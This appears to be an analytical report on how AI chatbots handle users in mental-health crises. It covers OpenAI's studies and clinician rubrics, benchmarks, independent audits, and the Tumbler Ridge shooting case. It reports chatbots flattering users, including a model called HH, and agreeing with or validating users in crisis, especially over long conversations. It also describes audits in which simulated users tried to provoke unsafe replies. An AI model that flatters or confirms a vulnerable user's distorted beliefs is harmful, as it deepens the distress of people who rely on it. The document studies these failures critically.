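The trial could not show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, because the researchers randomly assigned participants a kind of chatbot but not an amount of time to spend with it. People who socialized less at the start tended to use it more, so socializing less may have led to some of the heavy use. No group went without a chatbot, and more than 60% of the recruits did not complete the study. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to ChatGPT for hours.

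OpenAI's safety researchers suggested a reminder that would encourage users in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to press the product team for it. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The idea went no further until reports emerged of how badly some users had suffered. OpenAI introduced the reminder on 4 August 2025, more than four months after publishing the study.

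The sceptics were right that the study did not prove causation. But a pop-up reminder takes little work to build and is easy to remove, so the company could have tested it directly by showing it to a random half of the people in long sessions. A larger observational study would have taken longer and shown less about whether the reminder worked.

A month later, OpenAI accepted quite different evidence for HH, an A/B test that measured whether users liked the model. OpenAI described the test as small, though it may still have included far more than 981 people. Nobody had to show that HH would not make users more dependent, whereas the researchers who wanted the reminder had to convince colleagues that long sessions were doing harm.

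### Why harm takes more users to prove

Statistics make this imbalance worse. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give a common rule of thumb for the number of users a test needs. For an outcome that either happens to a user or does not, the rule is:

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / δ²

Here n is the number of users in each group, p is the usual rate of the outcome and δ is the smallest change the test should detect. By convention, the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and it should detect a real change of size δ 80% of the time. These two rates give 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, which is rounded to 16.

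OpenAI estimated, from a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that half of all users return the next day.

| Outcome | Usual rate | Change to detect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visit | 50% | 0.5 percentage points | 160,000 |
| Return visit | 50% | 5 percentage points (a tenth of the rate) | 1,600 |
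| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.007 percentage points (a tenth of the rate) | about 2.3 million |

With 2.3 million users in each group, about 1,600 people on the old version would show signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 1,760 on the new one. With 160,000 in each group, the expected numbers would be 112 and 123, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A test of that size would miss the increase almost nine times in ten. The product team would see a clear gain in return visits and no significant change in harm, and might well conclude that the new version was safe. Among the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, the same increase would mean about 56,000 more people showing these signs.

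Mistakes in detecting the harm further increase the number of users needed. If a classifier caught every true case but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users, most of its flags would be false alarms, and the test would need about 5.5 million users per group.

A small mental health app could never run such a test and would have to rely on clinical judgement, complaints and close study of individual cases. OpenAI could easily run it on ChatGPT, since two groups of 2.3 million make up less than 0.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users. At that scale the more common obstacle is that nobody measures the harm. When OpenAI tested HH, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The classifiers from the study with MIT already existed, but OpenAI had not made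 them part of the release process.

Research ethics can add to the difficulty. Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about, and opt in to, any experiment on their emotional well-being. That is sound for a study designed to look for psychological harm. But companies routinely test engagement without asking, and a more flattering chatbot can affect people's emotions whether or not anyone measures the result. Adding a measure of harm to a test that will run anyway does not change which version of the product anyone uses. It does require the company to analyse very private conversations, so users would need strong privacy protections.

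### Do return visits show that a product helps?

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for. It tracks return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This reasoning has some merit, since people tend to abandon tools that waste their time.

Evidence from other products supports part of the argument. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that a change which raised use in a short test rarely lowered it later. In an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

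Changes to the quality of content were among the exceptions. When Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When it sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Higher quality can therefore increase engagement eventually, but most A/B tests last two weeks or less, and on social media a change in ranking can take about a month to have half of its eventual effect on daily users.

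All of these comparisons are between early and later use. They help a company predict whether people will stay, but do not measure whether staying benefits them. Someone who talks to a chatbot until three every morning because they cannot sleep also counts as a returning user. A company can also raise its usage figures without improving the product. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that learns that activity on day seven predicts activity on day 60, and starts sending notifications every seven days.

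HH is a direct counterexample to OpenAI's argument. It increased daily returns in the test, but the company withdrew it within days because of how it behaved. The trial with MIT also provides evidence against the argument, though weaker, since the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. Users' strong attachment to GPT-4o is harder to interpret. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated was perhaps 100,000 people. One wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. These users clearly valued the model, and some may have been better off with it, but the number of visits cannot show whether they were.

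A company could check how far to trust engagement by comparing it with survey answers, as *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) suggests. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the company should rely on engagement less. The paper also notes that surveys produce far less data than observation and often ask about the session a user has just finished. Someone whom HH had just called a genius would probably have rated that session highly. Asking a week later whether the advice had turned out well would be more useful. After HH, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using people's feedback.

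Companies also argue that clinicians can be wrong about what benefits users, and they have some evidence. In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", partly because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than talking to friends. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal to describe the result. Under the new scoring, a like earned one point and a substantial comment earned 30. Publishers and political parties found that outrage drew comments, and Facebook staff warned that the platform was becoming angrier.

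The episode gives little reason to trust engagement metrics instead. The same documents show that Facebook wanted to reverse a fall in comments, and the scoring system rewarded comments. The psychological research may have been sound, but the score counted a furious argument between strangers as a meaningful interaction. A clinician who recommends a change therefore needs to see how engineers turn it into a score and ask for a test of its effects. OpenAI's researchers also needed to test their expectations, since they had thought voice would draw people into emotional use more than text would.

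### Well-being and engagement in the same experiment

When a company measures well-being and engagement in the same experiment, well-being usually does not change. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues gathered evidence from seven large platforms in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Changes to ranking typically shifted broad measures, such as life satisfaction, by less than 0.05 of a standard deviation (the usual spread of people's answers) after one to six months. By the rule of thumb above, a test needs 6,400 survey answers per group to detect a shift of 0.05, and 160,000 to detect a shift of 0.01.

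Facebook tested whether its 2018 feed change affected well-being. It surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those with the new feed to a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could have detected a shift of about 0.02 of a standard deviation, so the direct effect on the average person was probably very small. But if the change led publishers to make angrier posts, people in both groups may have seen them, and the comparison would have missed that part of the effect.

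Narrow measures are more useful than general well-being for judging a product change. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, while general well-being stayed the same. One platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but hardly change teenagers' overall well-being. A clinician who wants to influence a launch should therefore ask for a specific measure, such as lost sleep or unwanted messages.

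Deciding in advance whom to measure also helps. Suppose a new feature lowers well-being by 0.2 of a standard deviation, but only among the 1% of users who have an eating disorder. The average across all users falls by 0.002 of a standard deviation, and detecting that would take four million survey answers per group. Surveying only people with eating disorders would take 400 per group. Clinicians are well placed to say which users are at risk, and this may be their most useful contribution to an experiment's design.

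A company may reject a change that clearly improves a measure of harm if the change also lowers engagement. In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained an algorithm to predict which ones users would consider bad, and showed those less often. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) quotes the internal summary: "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning the number of times people opened Facebook. Facebook then approved a weaker version that left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions.

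The experiment's success metric was a reduction in bad posts, with sessions as the guardrail. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, set a similar condition that year for a proposal to stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of sharing. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team behind the proposal, he was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A launch gate for well-being would reverse these roles by requiring growth to come from changes that did not make users worse off.

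Facebook's spokesman told the Times that the company never changed the news feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but a drop in engagement could still have been enough to block a change. In the bad-for-the-world experiment, the stronger version worked as designed, and the drop in sessions was the only reason given in the summary for trying something else.

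## What have clinicians changed in the behaviour of AI chatbots?

Clinicians have changed how AI chatbots answer people who are suicidal, delusional or strongly attached to the chatbot. Company figures and independent tests suggest that newer models mostly handle such conversations better than older ones. The models still leave out much of what clinicians ask for, and they tend to do worse as conversations get longer. There is less evidence that clinicians have changed which features companies build, and very little that they have changed companies' goals. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which seems to have published more about its clinicians' work than its main competitors have.

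### From a clinician's judgement to a chatbot's answer

A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so clinicians cannot approve each one and instead influence the answers through examples and ratings. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how clinicians wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, analysed the model's answers, rated the safety of answers from different models and gave general advice. OpenAI also writes guides that describe each type of sensitive conversation and the good and bad ways to respond, and asks outside experts to review its definitions. It uses the guides to train the model and to test it before and after release.

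A rating on its own tells engineers little, because a low grade does not explain what was wrong. Written criteria are more informative. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, present a test of crisis support from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Clinicians gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20, and an answer's score is the share of the total weight that it earns:

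score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a user writes that they can't see the point of waking up tomorrow. The chatbot replies that this sounds like thoughts of suicide, says it is sorry the user is in so much pain and suggests talking to a friend. A clinician might grade the answer like this (the criteria and weights are invented):

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
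|---|---|---|
| Recognizes that the user may be thinking of suicide | 15 | Yes |
| Responds warmly and does not lecture | 10 | Yes |
| Asks whether the user is in immediate danger | 15 | No |
| Gives the number of a crisis line | 20 | No |

The answer earns 25 points out of 60, or 42%. Many readers would find it kind and sensible, but an engineer can see from the grading exactly what is missing. Some tests also subtract points. If one subtracted 10 points for promising to keep the conversation secret, and the chatbot had done so, its score would fall to 25%.

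In DistressBench, a language model drafted most of the criteria from clinicians' notes. The clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added 1,731 criteria of their own. But the drafting instructions fixed the list of topics, so every conversation got a criterion about safety disclaimers. The clinicians cut the weight of these criteria to about 5% of the total. A company that wants clinical judgement should probably let clinicians choose the topics as well.

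### The October 2025 update

OpenAI had built a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 of them worked on an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, and the company released the update on 3 October 2025. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 answers from the new model and earlier ones. OpenAI also graded the model automatically on over 1,000 difficult conversations in each area it tested and estimated how often undesired answers occurred in real use.

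| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Answers that passed the automated test, August GPT-5 and October GPT-5 | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |
| Estimated fall in undesired answers in real use since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

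With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The figure for suicide counts only people whose conversations contained explicit signs of planning or intent. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can alter the estimates substantially. Some users also belong to more than one group.

The clinicians' ratings are the most persuasive part of this evidence because they show that trained people could see the difference, but they show a smaller improvement than the automated scores. For psychosis and mania, failures on the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%, while clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired answers. Some of that gap may arise because the two comparisons used different older models and different conversations. Still, a manager who saw only the automated score would think the problem much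 closer to solved than one who saw the clinicians' ratings. OpenAI's post gives the fall in undesired answers but not their original rate, so a 39% fall could be from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of answers. Two people who guessed would also agree fairly often, so statisticians use a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

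κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the clinicians called half of the answers undesirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and an observed agreement of 74% would give a kappa of 0.48. If they called only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.19. OpenAI did not publish the split, but in either case, whether a model learns to give a particular answer can depend on which clinician the company asked.

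Clinicians agree more when they are asked specific questions. When three clinicians judged single criteria for Rein and colleagues, such as whether an answer named a crisis line, their average kappa was 0.64. When clinicians judged whether each chatbot message in a conversation was safe, a similar measure of agreement was about 0.03, which is close to chance. A company that asks its clinicians only whether an answer is "safe" may therefore learn very little from them.

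OpenAI also published sample answers. In one, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers talking to AI that it is there to add to what people offer and "not replace them". In another, it tells a user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts that no outside force can do this, suggests ways to calm down and gives a crisis number. Both answers end with a question that invites the user to keep talking, as therapists also do, although their sessions end after an hour.

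### Longer conversations in 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that the model's rate of safe answers had since risen by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. A rate that rises by 50% cannot have started above 67%, so the new test must have been much harder than the old one. The earlier 95% applied to one set of conversations and did not mean that ChatGPT had almost stopped failing.

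The company also introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry facts relevant to a serious risk from one conversation into later ones. A question about medicines can look ordinary on its own but alarming if the user spoke of suicide the day before. In tests that spread signs of danger over several conversations, safe answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, by then the default model, rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

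Psychiatrists and psychologists from the network helped decide when ChatGPT should write a summary, how much of the past it should cover and how long the model should use it. They were helping to design a feature, which is a larger role than grading answers. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note about suicidal intent could change how ChatGPT responds to someone in later conversations.

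### The same method in medicine

OpenAI had already used this method for medical questions. HealthBench, which it released in May 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In an example described by TechRound, a user finds a neighbour breathing but unresponsive on the floor. The answer should tell the user to ring the emergency number, open the airway, put the neighbour in the recovery position and be ready to start CPR. The sample answer earned 77% of the points.

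Many of the same physicians worked on ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Becker's Physician Leadership's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*. At the launch, HIT Consultant (2026) reported that more than 260 physicians had given feedback over 600,000 times in two years, on matters such as how urgently an answer should send someone to a doctor. By June 2026 they had reviewed more than 700,000 answers, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's researchers test new models against criteria based on this feedback.

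The June post also compares GPT-5.5 Instant with doctors. Physicians wrote answers to typical health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel rated the model's answers higher. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs or failed to ask for necessary information less often than the physicians did. OpenAI designed the comparison, which tested only written replies. A doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient and see them again.

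Outside tests have been less favourable, though they mostly cover other models or situations. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) summarizes a study in which 16 physicians graded 888 answers to the kind of questions patients ask. They considered 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, compared with 5% of Claude's. GPT-4o is much older than GPT-5.5 Instant, so this result and the more favourable one can both be right. A more worrying study tested ChatGPT Health itself. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York found it showed its suicide-crisis alerts inconsistently, even when users described specific plans for self-harm. The study appeared in February 2026, less than two months after the launch.

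OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Meta also report results on HealthBench, according to *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), so OpenAI's physicians now help define a good medical answer for other companies. But a high score does not show that a model handles mental health well. For *HealthBench-Psych*, three clinicians picked out the benchmark's conversations relevant to mental health and found 610, or 12.2% of the total. Only 19 of those were mainly about suicide or self-harm.

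They then tested 20 models on the 610 conversations. In three families, the newest model scored below its predecessor. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591, against 0.620 for Claude Opus 5; Kimi K3 scored 0.568, against 0.627 for Kimi K2.6; and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.610, marginally below the 0.624 for GPT-5.5. All three newer models had improved on general tests, so a company cannot assume that its clinicians' improvements to one model will carry over to the next.

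### What other companies disclose

Google publicly identifies its clinical director, and Anthropic has advertised for staff to turn clinical guidance into safeguards. Neither company appears to have published figures like OpenAI's on how many clinicians were involved and how many answers were rated.

The clearest public evidence of a clinician working at Microsoft is a declaration of interests in an academic paper. Matthew Nour, a psychiatrist at Oxford, is a principal applied scientist at Microsoft AI and owns Microsoft stock. He supervised *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an audit of chatbots' mental health risks. Microsoft AI paid for the part in which clinicians rated the chatbots' messages. The audit covers models from five other companies but not Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, so it shows only that a clinician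 employed by a technology company can publish unwelcome findings about competitors.

Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, hosted a fictional "Licensed CBT Therapist" that had logged nearly 46 million interactions, according to Digital Health Insights. The company faced lawsuits after a teenager's suicide. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators. This was a much larger change than any improvement in wording, but clinical advice does not seem to have been the main cause.

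Outside pressure also influenced OpenAI, though its effect there is harder to separate from that of clinical advice. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September and the improved model in October. It had been working with physicians since before the lawsuit, but it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests only that October, after months of reports about users in crisis. Clinicians probably shaped the changes themselves, and the reports and lawsuits helped determine when OpenAI made them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes planned safeguards and then a California court's decision to coordinate a group of lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health.

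Two American state laws now require chatbot operators to have a protocol for users in crisis, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), published on the website of a mental health app. A company can hire clinicians to write that protocol, but it no longer needs a clinician to persuade it to have one.

### Independent tests of conversations

Tests published in 2025 mostly cover models from before the October update. Digital Health Insights reports that in one, a Stanford team of psychologists, psychiatrists and computer scientists concluded that no chatbot could meet the demands of therapy, even with ideal instructions. Two tests from 2026 are more useful for judging what has changed since the update.

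In an audit published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Weilnhammer and colleagues ran 810 conversations with nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B. Another model played a user with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief. The researchers ran each of the 30 resulting profiles three times with each chatbot. The simulated user had up to ten turns to provoke an unsafe reply, and a separate model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

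Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 1.02. GPT-5 came second with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. These results support OpenAI's claim that its models had improved since GPT-4o. But the researchers used the developer interface, which lacks the memory and extra safeguards of the ChatGPT app, so they did not directly test the October update.

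The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. A supportive reply can look harmless by itself but worsen the user's problem when repeated. Someone with psychosis, for instance, may take each sympathetic reply as confirmation that a threat is real. A clinician who grades replies one at a time could approve every one and miss the cumulative effect.

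The researchers also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next five replies were less concerning than in the original version, so catching the first bad reply may also improve later ones. A language model produced most of these scores, but 27 clinicians also rated a sample of the messages, and each agreed slightly more closely with the model than with another clinician.

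Rein and colleagues tested 25 more recent models on 718 conversations. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria. GPT-5.6 Terra met 76.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 71.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.9%. Meta's first place deserves scrutiny because the company bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. Muse Spark 1.2 still came first when the researchers removed the Meta model from the panel of three AI judges. But it also wrote the longest answers, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 across all models, and a simple correction for length moved it down to seventh. That correction may be too harsh, since naming a crisis line and making a safety plan take words, though someone in crisis may not read such a long answer.

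The models rarely wrote anything harmful. Their main weakness, as in the invented example above, was leaving out practical steps. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognized the crisis, it omitted at least one step the clinician had asked for. Most of these answers still offered some way to reach human help, and only about one in 18 of the conversations the researchers checked offered none. The typical model met 46% of the criteria for calming a situation down, compared with 94.5% of those for avoiding harmful content.

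This test can also detect empty replies, which a test that only checks for harmful text would count as successes. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. These were common when the user was agitated and very rare when the user was planning suicide. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic or an intermediary's system had blocked the replies.

OpenAI's automated score of 91% for suicide and self-harm does not contradict these results. Its test measures whether an answer complies with OpenAI's own definition of acceptable behaviour, and an answer can do that while leaving out some of what a clinician wanted in that particular conversation, which is what the Scale AI test measures.

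The evidence on longer conversations supports the same conclusion but is more limited. Models scored 68.5% in conversations with several turns and 74.2% when the user wrote only once, though the longer conversations may simply have been harder. Testers also held 20 conversations of about 40 turns each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and tried to make it fail. It broke at least one safety rule in 18 of them, most often by flattering or agreeing with a user in crisis. No independent test yet shows how well ChatGPT's safety summaries work for people who use the app for weeks.

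### Answers, features and goals

The evidence that answers changed is strong, because clinicians' ratings, OpenAI's automated tests and outside audits agree. The clinicians' contribution is harder to measure, because engineers retrained the models at the same time and nobody has compared a model that clinicians helped to train with an otherwise identical one. The safest model in the *Nature Medicine* audit came from Anthropic, which has disclosed far less about its clinicians than OpenAI has. Anthropic may employ clinicians it doesn't mention, but the number of experts a company advertises is a poor guide to how its chatbot behaves.

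Clinicians have had some influence on features, for example through their work on safety summaries. OpenAI also credits experts with helping on the trusted contact feature, although NPR had trouble finding it in ChatGPT (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*). These accounts seldom include what the experts proposed or what the company rejected. The new safety tests for emotional reliance could matter more because they apply to every later model, but OpenAI did not promise in its October post to hold back a model that fails them.

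OpenAI may also have given up little by making the changes it has described. When it tested safety summaries in ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. Clinical advice that makes the product less popular is harder to accept, and OpenAI's posts contain no example of the company accepting such advice and reporting the loss.

There is very little sign that clinicians have influenced company goals. A leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. By October, ChatGPT's answers included a statement that it could not replace people, which was a real change. But the "Code Orange" message, with its target for daily users, came the same month.

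### Can a rater meet a duty to follow up?

Clinicians who rate chatbot answers under contract cannot follow up the way doctors are expected to check the results of tests they order, or therapists to ask again when they worry about a patient. They see an answer but not the person who might receive it, and they may never learn whether the company changed the model. They also cannot trace the effect of any one grade, because other clinicians may have graded the same answer differently.

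Pathologists rarely meet the patients whose tissue they examine, but they report to doctors who have a professional duty to act on the findings. A rater's report goes to a developer who normally has no such duty, so the rater cannot meet a full duty to follow up, and it would be unfair to discipline one for failing to. Only the company can see what its product does after release, and an employed clinician with access to those results is much better placed to follow up.

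A rater still has smaller duties. One who repeatedly sees the same dangerous answer should grade it low and also report the pattern, with reasons. If the company ignores the report, the APA code's duty to take reasonable steps would support raising it again with someone more senior. A British doctor who believed that patients were in danger could also go to a regulator. Raters can also test a public product such as ChatGPT themselves. One good answer proves little, but if the product still gave the dangerous answer, the rater would have a specific example to report.

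These duties become stronger when a company publicizes the raters' professional standing, as the AMA's guidance implies. OpenAI advertises its 260 physicians, and its HealthBench report names contributors with hospital affiliations. Before agreeing to such publicity, a physician could reasonably ask who reads reports of dangerous answers, how the company settles disagreements between raters, and whether it will share what happened after release. A physician who gets no answers can still grade honestly, but should object if the company describes the grading as medical oversight of the product.

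## Who has a duty to act when a company sees a user in danger?

A treating clinician has the clearest duty. In many US states, a therapist must act to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens, and in every state therapists owe a suicidal patient reasonable care. American courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot company has a similar duty to its users or to people they might hurt, so companies mostly write their own rules about when to step in. In June 2025, following its own rules, OpenAI banned the account of someone who later committed a mass shooting, but did not tell the police. Victims, their families and a Canadian province are now suing the company in California.

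### What a treating clinician must do

Therapists normally don't share what patients tell them, because many patients would otherwise say less. The exceptions include the patient's consent, suspected child abuse and serious danger. Federal privacy rules allow American clinicians to disclose information to prevent a serious and imminent threat, but state law determines whether they must.

The duty to protect goes back to a murder in Berkeley, California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore wrote to the campus police, asking them to detain Poddar. They found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter and told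 staff to take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

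Other states differ widely. In 2016 Washington's Supreme Court held that a psychiatrist could owe a duty to anyone a patient might foreseeably hurt, even if the patient had not named a target. In 1999 the Texas Supreme Court refused to create a duty to warn, so therapists there may report a danger to the police but do not have to.

Suicide risk falls under separate rules because the person in danger is the patient. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a woman who had killed herself argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them of the risk. A California appeal court declined to extend *Tarasoff* to self-inflicted harm, but the psychiatrist still owed his patient proper care. Today, a therapist usually meets that duty by asking whether the patient has a plan and the means to carry it out, agreeing on a safety plan and, if the danger is acute, arranging hospital care, against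 the patient's will if necessary.

Both duties depend on a treatment relationship. American law does not generally require anyone to stop one person from hurting another. *Tarasoff* made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with the patient. A chatbot company has not agreed to treat anyone, and its reviewers cannot examine a user or admit one to hospital. A staff psychiatrist who reads a flagged conversation probably does not become the user's doctor, although a professional code may still require the psychiatrist to object to how the company handles the conversation.

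Federal law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but has no equivalent rule for threats of violence. Courts could impose a duty to act, since California's have recognized special relationships outside medicine. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. A plaintiff could argue that a company also has a special relationship with a user if its product has talked to them for months and it can cut off their access. But the university had a relationship with the victims, while a chatbot company may have one only with the attacker.

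Sometimes the clinician who has a duty to act doesn't know that the person is in danger. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29. For months she had confided in a ChatGPT therapist called Harry, in conversations that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, but her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. OpenAI held the conversations but was not yet searching for signs of distress.

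### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

According to one of the lawsuits, OpenAI's software had picked out her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team then read the conversations, decided that they "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The plaintiffs call the reviewers trained threat-assessment professionals, not clinicians. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. Van Rootselaar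 opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

The two sides disagree about who made the decision. Plaintiffs who sued in April 2026 blamed the company's leadership in general (Michigan Public, 2026). In September a new group of plaintiffs alleged that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, had overruled the reviewers. They said that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him had made the decision and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had ratified it. They made this claim "on information and belief", which means that they believe it but do not know it first-hand.

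Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations played any part. In the statement NPR published, he did not say who made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended a referral. No court has tested either account.

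OpenAI has been clearer about the threshold it applied. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Canadian government the account had not met its standard of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In its letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said its reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

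This test required imminence, so it was narrower than a California therapist's duty, which depends on how serious the threat is and whether the victim is identifiable. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the company may have been right that it was not imminent in June 2025, but a threat can be serious long before it is imminent. By closing the account, OpenAI also lost its best way to tell whether the danger was growing, unless it could recognize her when she came back.

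Within weeks of the shooting, OpenAI said that under its new protocol it would refer the shooter's account to the police if it discovered the account today, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's criteria as flexible enough to cover users who do not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. In April, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. An apology is not an admission of legal liability, but together with the new protocol it makes the original decision hard to defend as good policy.

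The lawsuits are still at an early stage. The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first in March (Associated Press, 2026). Families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September cases because it had left mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then filed its own suit, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

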